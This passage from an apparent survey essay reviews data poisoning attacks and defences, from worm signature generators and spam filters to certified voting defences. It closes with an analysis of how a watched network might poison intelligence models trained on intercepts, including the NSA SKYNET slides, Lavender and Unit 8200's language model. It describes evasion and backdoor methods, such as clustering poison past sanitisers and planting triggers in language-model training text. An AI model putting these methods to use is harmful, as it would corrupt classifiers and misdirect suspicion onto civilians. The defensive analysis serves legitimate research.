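Running every request on a monitored server is slow, so many designs used signs of a worm that were quicker to check. Autograph relied on its list of scanning machines. Other systems treated all traffic to honeypots (machines set up only to attract attacks) as suspicious. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) designed a worm that sends each victim a fake along with the real infection attempt. The fake is a scrambled copy without the bytes that the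 exploit needs. Both come from the same machine at about the same time, so both enter the pool of suspicious traffic.

Polygraph was designed to handle some innocent traffic in that pool, and its designers had reported that it tolerated at least 80% noise. It grouped similar samples and wrote a signature for each group. Perdisci and colleagues defeated the grouping by giving each worm and its fake the same few random strings, which no other sample contained. Polygraph then tended to group each worm with its own fake, and the resulting signature could not recognise the next copy of the worm.

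To mislead the Bayes signature, they took a string that was fairly common in web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", cut it into overlapping nine-character pieces, and scattered the pieces through the fakes. The learner scored each piece as separate evidence, so a request from that version of Firefox, which contains all six pieces, received nearly the same score six times. In one test with ten worms and ten fakes, the highest threshold that still caught the worms blocked 11.74% of innocent requests, and the next higher threshold missed every worm. The test measured on real web traffic much the same effect that *Paragraph* derives by formula.

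The table shows how often the attack succeeded in two sets of tests, which used different strings. The first set had 45 runs and the second had 20. A Bayes signature counted as defeated if it blocked more than 1% of innocent requests.

| Signature defeated | One fake per worm | Two fakes per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% and 65% | 88.9% and 95% |
| Ordered list of tokens | 60% and 40% | 73.3% and 90% |
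| Bayes | 100% and 90% | 100% and 100% |
| All three in the same run | 44.4% and 20% | 62.2% and 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues write that 50% noise could prevent useful signatures "a majority of the times". That holds for the Bayes signature, but with one fake per worm, Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in most runs. This is still bad for the defender, who would not know which of the three signatures to trust. The researchers wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original software was not public.

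An attacker can exploit the same weakness without a worm. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described how to make such a system block its owner's normal traffic. Against Autograph, the attacker would scan the network from a few machines, so that Autograph flags them as suspicious, and then send ordinary requests from each. The attack needs more than one machine because Autograph ignores content that comes from a single address. Autograph would turn the common parts of those requests into signatures, and the defender's own filter would block legitimate users. Kim and Karp had foreseen that attackers might deliberately submit innocent traffic, and hoped that checking new signatures at many sites would expose the bad ones.

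In a second paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), the same two researchers argued that testing each signature on stored normal traffic before using it is not enough protection. Their analysis and their experiments with Polygraph and a successor called Hamsa indicated that improved attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google. Stored traffic does not contain next week's news pages, so the test can miss signatures that would block them. A test that tolerates a few false positives can also pass many signatures that each block a little normal traffic.

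### Harmless files in antivirus collections

All these attacks took place in laboratories. Antivirus companies have met something similar in practice, because they share suspicious files and learn from one another's verdicts. They do this, for example, through VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through dozens of scanners and passes the results to the scanners' makers.

In 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab presented an experiment on its competitors. It created ten harmless files, marked them as malicious in its own product, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. According to Kaspersky, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the files within a week and a half. The false labels spread because companies copied them.

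In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious claim from two unnamed former Kaspersky employees. They said the company had secretly added malicious-looking code to copies of common, harmless files and submitted them anonymously, hoping that rival products would disable the originals on customers' computers. Kaspersky denied this and said it had been a victim of such files itself. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier told Reuters that unknown parties were trying to cause false positives. A research director at Microsoft recalled that in 2013 its product had quarantined a harmless printer file because someone had added bad code to a copy. The affected companies' accounts are fairly good evidence that somebody poisoned the collections, but the claim that Kaspersky was responsible rests on two anonymous sources.

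The printer file resembles the attacks in *Paragraph* more than it resembles Kaspersky's experiment. A file with bad code inside it is correctly labelled "malicious", but the product wrongly learned to recognise the parts the doctored copy shared with the original.

### Features the attacker cannot choose

Hamsa resisted random decoys better than Polygraph because it stopped adding tokens to a signature once the signature caused few enough false positives. With 400 decoys, p at 0.995 and 100 samples, it missed 5% of worms, while Polygraph missed 70%. An attacker who could also inject noise might still predict which decoys Hamsa would choose and drop them. Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues found another way to poison Hamsa and proposed a modified system, LISABETH, to prevent it.

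*Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) derives signatures from the flaw in the software rather than from patterns in the attacker's bytes. The method starts from one sample of an exploit, analyses how the vulnerable program handles it, and works out which inputs would trigger the same flaw. If a program reserves 256 bytes for a name and fails to check the length, the signature matches any request with a longer name, regardless of decoys elsewhere in the request. Newsome and colleagues recommended this kind of analysis because it ignores features that don't affect whether the exploit works. It is harder to deploy than a pattern extractor because the defender needs the vulnerable program and has to run or analyse it.

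This remedy is possible because a worm has to do something to a particular program, and the defender can check what it did. The attacker still supplies the sample, but the program determines which of the worm's features matter. A person who labels a message as relevant has no comparable way to test which words made it so.

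## Which general defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

A defender who cannot test which features of an item matter has to search the training data for signs of poisoning, or train the model to limit any one example's influence. Several defences of both sorts work with many kinds of classifier. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) argues that such defences should be evaluated against an attacker who knows the procedure, because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates.

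### Cleaning by a vote over time

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to remove attacks from the traffic that trains an anomaly detector. It assumed that any particular attack appears only briefly, while normal traffic recurs.

Their procedure cuts the traffic into slices of about three hours and trains a small model on each. All the small models then judge every packet in a further stretch of traffic. The defender discards any packet that more than a fraction V of them call abnormal, and trains the final detector on the rest. If an attack appeared in a fraction p of the slices, the models from those slices accept it and the others flag it. Cleaning therefore removes the attack as long as

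p < 1 − V

Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic from three servers. The Anagram detector caught none of the attack packets when trained on raw traffic and all of them when trained on cleaned traffic, with at most 0.34% false positives. Cleaning raised the detection rate of a second detector, Payl, from between 0% and 64% to between 61% and 87%. The researchers chose the V that gave the best detection, so these figures are favourable.

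Suppose V is 0.35 and there are 100 slices. An attack packet survives cleaning if it appeared in 65 of them. An attacker can do this by sending it once every three hours for about eight days, which adds far less than 1% to the traffic. Cretu and colleagues went further and put the same attack packet in every slice. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, and the false positive rate did not rise, so the operator would have had no warning.

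The attacker has to repeat the same code. When the researchers put 20 differently scrambled pieces of attack code into each slice, the small models still flagged all 100 new versions, because most of the byte sequences in them were unfamiliar.

The proposed remedy for persistent attacks is for each site to share a model of the traffic it discarded, so that its partners can remove anything similar from their own training data. With one poisoned site and two clean ones, this brought detection back to 100%. It would fail against an attacker who poisoned every site at once. A dishonest partner could also cause other sites to discard harmless traffic, a problem that Cretu and colleagues left for later work.

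### A separate model for the poison

Poison that arrives steadily may still differ from clean examples in its content. In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) use such differences to protect a naive Bayes spam filter, which counts words as SpamBayes does. Such a filter normally keeps one table of word frequencies for ham and one for spam. The defence adds a second spam table, where the poison can collect.

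To fill the tables, the program estimates how likely each message labelled spam is to have come from each table, then recalculates the tables, weighting each message by those estimates. It repeats both steps until the results settle. The defender then uses a statistical test that penalises complexity to check whether two tables describe the messages better than one. If they do, the defender discards the table whose messages mostly look like ham.

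How the defender starts the two tables depends on when the poison arrived. If it arrived during retraining, he already has a clean spam table and knows which messages are new. He starts one table from the old spam and the other from the new messages, giving most weight to those that resemble ham. If the poison was in the first training set, he has no clean spam table. He then starts one table from everything labelled spam, including the poison, and the other from the ham, and relies on the repeated steps to separate the poison from the real spam. Miller and colleagues regard RONI as impractical in this second case because it needs an initially clean filter.

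The training data consisted of almost 16,000 emails, half of them spam, plus as many as 100,000 attack messages of ordinary length made of ham words. When the poison arrived during retraining, the defence kept accuracy at around 90%, even when the attacker had written 93% of the messages labelled spam. The ordinary filter's accuracy dropped rapidly once there were more than 20,000 attack messages. When the poison was in the first training set, the defence did about as well as the ordinary filter against weak attacks and far better against strong ones. The defence can withstand such a large majority of poisoned spam because the attacker has not touched the ham, which the program uses to recognise the poison.

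Neither of the two attacks in the tests was designed to beat the defence, but an attacker who knew about it might do so by mixing words typical of poison with words typical of spam. Suppose that the two tables start with equal weight and that a message contains ten words, each twice as common in the poison table as in the spam table. The odds that the message is poison are 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1. If five of the words are instead twice as common in the spam table, the odds are even. Real spam with a competitor's name added, as in the focused attack, would probably stay in the genuine spam table and train the filter to block the name.

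Miller and colleagues left the simultaneous poisoning of spam and ham to later work. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) extends the method to handle poisoned samples in several classes at once and reports better results than three other defences on five data sets. In these tests, too, the attacks targeted the classifiers and not the cleaning procedure.

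### Outlier removal and its error bound

Steinhardt and colleagues studied a simpler kind of cleaning, which removes examples that lie too far from others with the same label. Their sphere rule keeps an example if it is close enough to the centre of its class. Their slab rule measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The defender applies both rules, then uses the remaining examples to train a linear classifier, which judges an item by a weighted sum of its features.

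For this procedure they derived an approximate limit on the damage from any attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and let θ be any model at all. After poisoning, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most

L(θ) + ε·W(θ)

Here L(θ) is the average loss of θ on the clean data, and W(θ) is its largest loss on any example that the rules would let through. The bound holds because training picks the model with the smallest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. That model's total cannot exceed the total for θ, which is at most L(θ) + ε·W(θ). Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed L(θ) + ε·W(θ) either.

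Each mistake has a loss of at least 1 under the measure they use, so the limit also applies to the error rate. Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 2 on any permitted example. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09, or an error rate of 9%. If the rules permit examples on which the model's loss is 10, the limit rises to 33%.

The bound assumes that future items resemble the clean training data and that the rules discard little important data. It does not cover neural networks. Calculating it also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a working system.

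They first gave the defender the true centres of the two classes, which no real defender knows. Even with 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, they could certify an error rate of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. Film reviews were much easier to poison, and 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether the writer liked the film, so the attacker had many ways to poison the data within the rules.

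A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the image classifiers were still safe. With 30%, the attacker could shift a centre and so turn the slab to let his examples through, and the error rate on the handwritten digits rose from 1% to 40%.

### Why clustered poison looks ordinary

A year later, the same researchers attacked data cleaning directly in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They tested five cleaning rules, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. On a set of 4,137 Enron emails, 3% poison, or about 124 messages, raised the error rate from 3% to 24% whichever rule the defender used. On the film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which did not account for the rules, failed against them.

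The attacks evaded the defences mainly by placing poisoned examples in clusters. One rule discards an example if its fifth-nearest neighbour is too far away, say more than a distance of 10. It would discard a single poisoned message at a distance of 50 from everything else. But if six nearly identical poisoned messages sit in the same place, each has five close neighbours, so the rule keeps them all. Because the rule removes a fixed 5% of examples, it discards unusual honest messages instead.

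Clustered poisoned examples get past other rules for similar reasons. One rule discards examples that fit badly with a model trained on all the data, but fitting a whole cluster reduces the model's training error more than fitting a single odd example. Another looks for examples outside the main directions of variation, but a cluster can pull those directions towards itself, much as chaff did on the Abilene network. Poisoned examples can reinforce each other because one person designs them all, whereas legitimate outliers usually arise independently.

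The sphere and slab rules are harder to evade this way, since 3% poison barely moves the centre of a class. Koh and colleagues calculated the most harmful examples that would still lie within these rules' limits. They also proved that clustering the poison doesn't weaken an attack on common linear classifiers, because copies of two examples, one in each class, can do as much damage as any more varied set. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can vary each copy slightly at random.

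This attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and he chooses the labels of his examples. The attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could add only to the spam class, so he might not reach 24%. The poison might also look strange to a human reader, because it is a list of word counts that need not correspond to a sentence. But Koh and colleagues were interested in collections too large for people to read.

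Confidence in data cleaning has not recovered since this result. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a reason to prefer defences with provable guarantees. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed an attack on language models that survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

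*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a milder failure in models that summarise text. Its filter flags training examples with an unusual influence on the model. It normally found 90.4% of the poison, but 73.8% when the attacker spread his examples evenly from low influence to high. A separate check on the finished models still identified every poisoned one, though narrowly in this case, with a score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5. The paper concludes that at least one of the two defences always worked, but this applies only to the attack strategies its researchers thought of.

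### Voting instead of cleaning

A defender can also leave the poison in the training data and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into many slices, trains a separate sub-model on each, and lets the sub-models vote on every new item. A hash, which is a fixed calculation based only on an example's content, assigns each example to a slice. An added example therefore cannot move any other example to a different slice and can affect only one sub-model.

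Suppose that 250 sub-models judge a message, and 160 of them call it relevant while 90 call it irrelevant. In the worst case, each poisoned message changes one vote. After 34 poisoned messages the vote is 126 to 124, and the answer is still "relevant". The 35th makes it 125 to 125, so the result depends on the rule for ties, and the 36th reverses it. In general, if the winning class has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of poisoned examples that cannot change the answer is

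⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 if they go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives 34 or 35.

This holds even if the attacker knows the hash and sends each message to the sub-model where it will do the most harm. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also holds for backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

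The guarantee lowers accuracy, because each sub-model learns from only a small part of the data. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On a harder collection of photographs, they could guarantee it for at least half against nine.

Later work has improved on these numbers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example in several sub-models according to a fixed plan. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many changed labels it would take to change a sub-model's vote, instead of pessimistically assuming that one is enough. If every sub-model in the example above needed three changed labels, the attacker would have to change at least 105 instead of 35. For the median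 photograph, 10 sub-models analysed this way withstood 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 did. The method covers only attacks on labels, and the main results are for idealised neural networks of infinite width.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, voting with the most data-efficient learner already comes within a constant factor of that limit, so there may be little room for improvement.

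The sub-models must not share anything the attacker can influence. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies the same kind of vote to programs that a computer infers from examples, and assumes that the attacker may know the groups. It points out that if the sub-models shared a vocabulary extracted from the examples, one corrupted example could affect several of them and invalidate the guarantee. The same would apply to text classifiers built on a shared language model if the operator had updated that model on the intercepted messages.

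### An opponent in every slice

In the earlier invented example, 2,000 of the 100,000 messages in the general pool came from the watched network. With 250 sub-models, each trains on about 400 messages, about eight of them from the network. Even a unanimous vote guarantees the answer against at most 125 poisoned messages, so the guarantee would not apply if all 2,000 were poisoned. To guarantee the answer against all 2,000, the service would need at least 4,000 sub-models that all agreed, each trained on about 25 messages. In the small pool, where the network wrote 900 of 1,000 messages, it would need 1,800 sub-models, more than there are messages.

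An attack can still fail after the guarantee is lost. Splitting the data does little against an attack that depends on the attacker's share of the data, because his share is about the same in each slice. But it helps against an attack that needs a certain number of examples. The attacker who could teach SpamBayes a made-up word with nine spam messages would need nine in the training data for each of at least 126 sub-models, a majority of the 250, or at least 1,134 messages in total.

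Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, split the training data by time so that their defence does not have to assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose 24 sub-models each train on one month of data and vote 18 to 6. An attack that lasts five months can change at most five votes, so the vote is at worst 13 to 11, even if the attacker sent a million messages. If each sub-model trains on n consecutive months, an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 of them. The defender needs reliable dates, but the attacker may choose when to send his messages.

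This defence is newer than the vote that Cretu and colleagues used for cleaning but similar to it, and a persistent attacker defeats it in the same way. A spammer may run a campaign for a few weeks, but someone who has been writing throughout the 24 months could have influenced every sub-model.

Guarantees better suited to continual retraining are still at an early stage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers models that an operator updates periodically while the attacker adapts. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) allows for attackers who insert arbitrary examples, and suggests that its approach could be combined with voting.

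### A clean majority or a trusted set

All these defences need some honest data. Cretu and colleagues' method needs most time slices to be free of a given attack, or a partner site free of that attack. Outlier removal needs honest examples to find the centre of each class, and voting needs enough sub-models untouched by the attacker. Among the more specialised defences, RONI needs honest mail for its tests, ANTIDOTE needs mostly clean measurements, and the false-positive brake needs items that the operator knows to be honest.

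If the opponent writes most of a pool, cleaning it can do harm. If he wrote 900 of 1,000 messages, the average lies among his, and a rule that removes the most unusual 5% will mostly remove other people's. A vote over time would also treat his habits as normal and anything rarer as suspect.

The defender then needs a trusted set of examples from outside the pool, whose origin and labels he has reason to believe the opponent did not influence. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to data whose items are linked to one another, and its version includes such a set. In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, the clean ham was the trusted set.

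## Which attacks would work on a model retrained on intercepted traffic?

Whether an intelligence service has a clean majority or a trusted set depends on how it collects and labels its training data, and agencies publish very little about how they do this. The public evidence is mainly leaked slides and press investigations that rely on anonymous sources.

### Models trained on intercepts

The most detailed example is *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in June 2012 and The Intercept published in May 2015. The analysts knew the phones of seven couriers, who apparently worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They searched the records of about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. The records contained metadata, such as where a phone was and how often it received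 calls, but not what anyone said. The analysts calculated 80 features for each phone from this metadata.

The analysts' first detector was an average of the known couriers. Kloft and Laskov studied the same kind of model, but theirs averaged normal behaviour instead of the targets. To test the detector, the analysts left out one courier at a time and checked whether a model trained on the other six could find him. When they set it to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of other people. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18%. The analysts then collected more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%, which is still about 4,400 people out of 55 million.

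Israel's Unit 8200 has used AI for nearly a decade to sort the communications it intercepts for the army, according to the Arab News article *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation*. Fortune (2024) described Lavender, an Israeli program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants. It learned from communication patterns and other data.

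*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, revealed that Unit 8200 was building a large language model from intercepted conversations. One source put the training text at 100 billion words of Arabic, part of it from surveillance. The unit wanted ordinary talk too, and a security source called even a phone call about meeting someone outside a school "gold" for training. Unit 8200 already used smaller models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis, but the reporters imply that only the large model learned from the unit's collection of millions of conversations.

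These public accounts describe a classifier trained on intercepted metadata and a language model trained on intercepted conversations, but none describes a classifier that a service regularly retrains on the content of messages. The NSA slides present a single experiment and mention no retraining schedule. The Israeli language model was still in training in the second half of 2024. The reporters could not establish whether the army had put it to use, and the army declined to answer their specific questions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds no indication that the army had a process for correcting Lavender while using it.

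Outsiders know almost as little about who labels the data. To label theirs, the NSA analysts used the known identities of seven couriers, took others from colleagues' reports, and assumed that phones drawn at random belonged to harmless people. According to Fortune, Lavender's training set included some civil defence workers, so someone apparently used a loose definition of a militant.

A search of one large archive of scientific preprints, limited to papers since June 2024, found no case of anyone poisoning an intelligence model. It returned general surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). The search did not cover news reports, so a public case may exist, though an agency that discovered poisoning would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* discusses corrupting an enemy's data as a military strategy. It describes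 how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, but this was an error with no sign of poisoning.

### How the setting differs from spam and network defence

The table compares the three settings. Much of the last column is inference from the few public accounts.

| | Spam filter | Network detector | Model trained on intercepts |
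|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the data | Spammers write the spam, other people the legitimate mail | Mostly ordinary users | The watched people, those they talk to and, in bulk collection, whole populations |
| Attacker's share by pool | Small in all mail, potentially large in the spam class | Usually small; 5.5% to 15% needed in the web test | Small in a general pool, up to 90% in the invented network's own pool |
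| Source of labels | Users or the filter itself | Often none: whatever raises no alarm counts as normal | Mostly unknown; identity, analysts' reports and assumption in the NSA's case |
| Feedback to the attacker | Quick: he can send mail to his own account | Often quick: the attack works or fails | Rare, late and ambiguous |
| Cost of writing poison | Very low | Low, if the traffic raises no alarm | High: it may attract attention and get in the way of real communication |
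| Selection by the collector | Little | Little | Strong in targeted collection, weak in bulk collection |
| How soon errors surface | Quickly for missed spam, slowly or never for lost mail | Often when an attack does damage | After months or years, or never |

How the service labels messages largely determines which attacks are possible. If it labels everything a watched network writes as relevant because of who wrote it, the network, like a spammer, can add to only one class. If analysts read each message and label it correctly, the network can still choose what else its relevant messages contain. If the service treats unread messages as irrelevant, the network can add to the irrelevant class by writing messages dull enough that analysts skip them. A service might well use all three rules in the same training set.

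The network's share of the data depends on how the service collects it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) reports that the NSA had almost 350,000 foreign targets under one US surveillance law in 2025. If a model learned equally from all of them, a network of 35 people would supply about 0.01% of its data. The share would be even smaller in bulk collection. The NSA's SOMALGET programme recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each one for 30 days. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Unit 8200's cloud storage holds the calls of a much larger pool of ordinary civilians than before. A service that builds a separate model of one network loses the protection that the network's small share would give.

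### Flooding with ordinary words

The dictionary attack made SpamBayes block legitimate mail. Against an intelligence service, the same attack would make the classifier pass large numbers of harmless messages to analysts. It would work only if the model gives weight to individual words, the service labels all messages from the monitored network as relevant regardless of content, and nobody limits how much text one sender can contribute.

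The first two conditions could hold, but the last almost certainly does not. A Usenet attack message contained 90,000 words, which would take ten hours to speak at 150 words a minute. One percent of the Israeli language model's training text would be a billion words, or more than 100,000 hours of talk. Anyone who suddenly produced text on that scale would stand out in the metadata, whatever the words were. A small network therefore has little chance of flooding such a model.

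Ordinary words can confuse a classifier even without a flood. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post report, reports that Hamas operatives used "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb. One person familiar with the work asked, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" An internal audit found that the Israeli system could not tell coded conversations from ones about fruit.

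SpamBayes's formula illustrates how retraining might make this worse. Suppose the service labels the network's 2,000 messages in the general pool as relevant and the other 98,000 as irrelevant. If "watermelon" appears in 1% of both, its score is a neutral 0.5. If the network adopts it as a code word and uses it in 80 more messages, or 5% of its total, the score rises to 0.83. The higher score makes the retrained model more likely to flag the coded messages, but also the 980 harmless messages that contain the word. The network can therefore cause false positives without trying to poison the model, just by using a code word to evade the current one.

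### Focused attacks on rare terms

Changing the score of a rare word takes far fewer messages. Suppose a surname appears in five of the 98,000 irrelevant messages and in none of the network's. If the network then mentions the surname in one message, its raw score rises from 0 to 0.91, which smoothing reduces to 0.85. In the SpamBayes example, it took about five messages to bring a rare word to 0.5, because spam and legitimate mail were equally common. Here the relevant class is so small that one message in it counts as much as 49 irrelevant ones.

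The attack therefore needs a term that honest people seldom use, and messages containing it have to enter training labelled as relevant. Both conditions are plausible, because village names, nicknames and family names are rare in almost any large collection, and a service may well label a known network's messages as relevant because of who wrote them. A newer model would probably not remove the problem, since Li and colleagues' filter was built on a language model and still learned to associate a single brand name with spam.

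The likely result is a false positive about someone outside the network. The network might cause this deliberately, to direct suspicion at a rival, or accidentally, by mentioning people in passing. Some systems can be misled in a similar way without retraining. The Jerusalem Post lists being named in Hamas files and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant among the factors that raised a person's Lavender score. Militants could influence both factors, because they write the files and can join the groups. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that Lavender's reported indicators risk capturing civilians who match them only by coincidence.

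The harm from a false positive depends on what happens next. In the NSA's system, analysts sorted through the results of the automated search, according to the ACLU's copy of a second *SKYNET* presentation (2015). An analyst who reads a message about a cousin's wedding can discard it in seconds. But +972 Magazine's sources described the human check on Lavender's results as a "rubber stamp". They also said that in the West Bank a vague suspicion is often enough for detention without trial. Under those conditions the focused attack is a serious danger, mostly to people who belong to neither the service nor the network.

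### Gradual drift

A network that wants to go unnoticed might try to change what the service regards as normal. This can work if the model learns from messages that raised no alarm, the service retrains it on recent data, and the network writes much of that data.

In the earlier invented example, the watched network wrote 2,000 of the 100,000 messages in the general pool and 900 of the 1,000 messages in its own pool. If the service runs an averaging detector on each pool, Kloft and Laskov's expression ν/(1 − ν) limits how far, in radii, the network can expect to move each detector's centre.

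| Pool | Poisoned messages | Share of the pool (ν) | Limit on expected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2,000, all the network's messages | 2% | 0.02 |
| Network's own | 900, all the network's messages | 90% | 9 |
| Network's own | 450, half of them | 45% | 0.82 |
| Network's own | 90, a tenth of them | 9% | 0.10 |

In the general pool, the network can barely move the centre. The nearest web exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests lay 0.058 radii outside the normal region, too far for so small a shift to reach, but nobody has published such distances for intercepted messages. In the network's own pool, a limit of 9 gives the service no useful protection. If 1,000 new messages arrived each month and the detector updated after each one, the expected displacement would be 0.86 after a month and 6.3 after a year.

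However, a network that turned every message into poison would have none left for its own business. If it wrote a tenth of its messages as poison and the rest as before, the limit in its own pool would fall from 9 to 0.10. The rest count as honest data here because they stay near the old average and pull the centre back. The true limit for a capable network probably lies between these two values, because people can also conduct real business in a gradually changing style.

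The formula covers only the simple averaging detector, and its limit of 9 holds only if the detector keeps learning from messages it has flagged. The 0.02 and the 9 are not predictions for a neural network or a random forest, but they do suggest which pool a service should worry about. The NSA analysts had already given up averaging in 2012 because it raised so many false alarms.

Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the trained model. They consider this realistic for a web server, because someone who can watch its traffic sees roughly the data the detector is trained on. A watched network cannot see the general pool, which consists mostly of strangers' messages. But it wrote 90% of its own pool, so it could reconstruct much of the model trained on it if it guessed the method and the features. It could not see the alarm threshold, though, and a change that went too far would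 bring its messages to an analyst.

Drift also happens when nobody intends it. According to The Jerusalem Post, frequent changes of address and phone number raised a person's Lavender score. Many civilians have to change both during a war, so a model that was never retrained would flag more and more of them, but retraining it might also lower the scores of militants with the same habits.

Gradual poisoning is therefore unlikely to work against a model trained on a general pool, but it could plausibly work against a model of a single network. Its success there would depend largely on how long the service keeps its training data. If the service trained only on a 30-day store like the one in the Bahamas, the network's earlier habits would be gone from the data within a month. Nobody outside the services knows how common such short windows are.

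### Misleading features under correct labels

In experiments, Newsome and colleagues defeated Polygraph by adding features unrelated to the exploit to genuine, correctly labelled worms. This attack carries over to intercepts better than any of the others. It requires an opponent who writes the examples the model must recognise, and a labeller who can judge an item as a whole but not which of its features matter. Both conditions are almost unavoidable when the target is a particular group of people. Even if analysts correctly label a message "relevant", the model must still infer whether the place name, the greeting or the hour of sending was the reason.

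A small number of examples makes the problem worse. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes the statistician Patrick Ball saying there are very few known terrorists on whom to train and test such a model. The NSA began with seven couriers and 80 features. Most of the features were presumably quantities, but suppose each was a yes-or-no habit that half the population shares. The expected number of habits that all seven couriers share by chance would be 80 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.6. If each courier had kept to each habit with a probability of 90%, the expected number would be about 38. Newsome and colleagues used the same calculation for decoys in worms.

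The slides may contain an example of a model making a mistake without anyone misleading it. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the analysts thought the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. They listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who travels to interview militants may well move around much as a courier does. If that explains his score, the model had learned a pattern that was true of couriers but not specific to them.

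To exploit this weakness, a network would have to keep up an irrelevant habit long enough for the model to rely on it, then drop the habit. The model would miss some messages until analysts found new examples by other means. It is less clear how much the network would gain. Polygraph's conjunction signatures failed as soon as one required token was missing, but most modern classifiers add up many weak signs. Losing one habit would lower a message's score without necessarily bringing it below the threshold. A language model has also already learned much about word meanings from earlier training, which may help it give less weight to an odd greeting.

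The condition for the attack clearly holds, but the size of the effect is unknown. Recovery might also take longer than the worm experiments suggest. A monitored server could produce a fresh, verified sample of a worm within minutes, but an intelligence service might wait months for another confirmed message from a network that the model has stopped flagging.

### Rare triggers

A watched network would presumably want a backdoor that makes the classifier label any message containing a chosen phrase "irrelevant". This requires training data in which the phrase appears with that label, often enough and in the right kind of message. If the service labels everything the network writes as relevant, the model learns to flag the phrase instead.

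A service that treats unread messages as irrelevant would provide the necessary labels. The NSA analysts did something like this when they assumed that random phones belonged to harmless people. This was much safer than it sounds because they drew only 100,000 phones from about 55 million, or one in 550. An opponent would need about 27,500 phones to get 50 into that sample. Random sampling from a large population therefore protects somewhat even against attacks that need only a fixed number of examples. A pool of messages from one network offers no such protection, because most of the unread messages would be the network's own.

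A harmless message that contains the trigger, even if correctly labelled, teaches the model only that the trigger is a weak sign of harmlessness. To override strong signs of relevance, the trigger would probably have to appear alongside them in messages that are still labelled irrelevant. Analysts would label such messages correctly if they read them, and they would tend to read the ones that looked suspicious. A hidden trigger in a message classifier therefore seems unlikely unless the service relies heavily on automatic labels, including those from its previous model.

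The Israeli language model is more exposed, because it learns from unlabeled text and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested. No staff could read 100 billion words, and the unit wanted ordinary conversations because there were so many of them. A network could therefore plausibly get a few hundred unusual passages into the training text.

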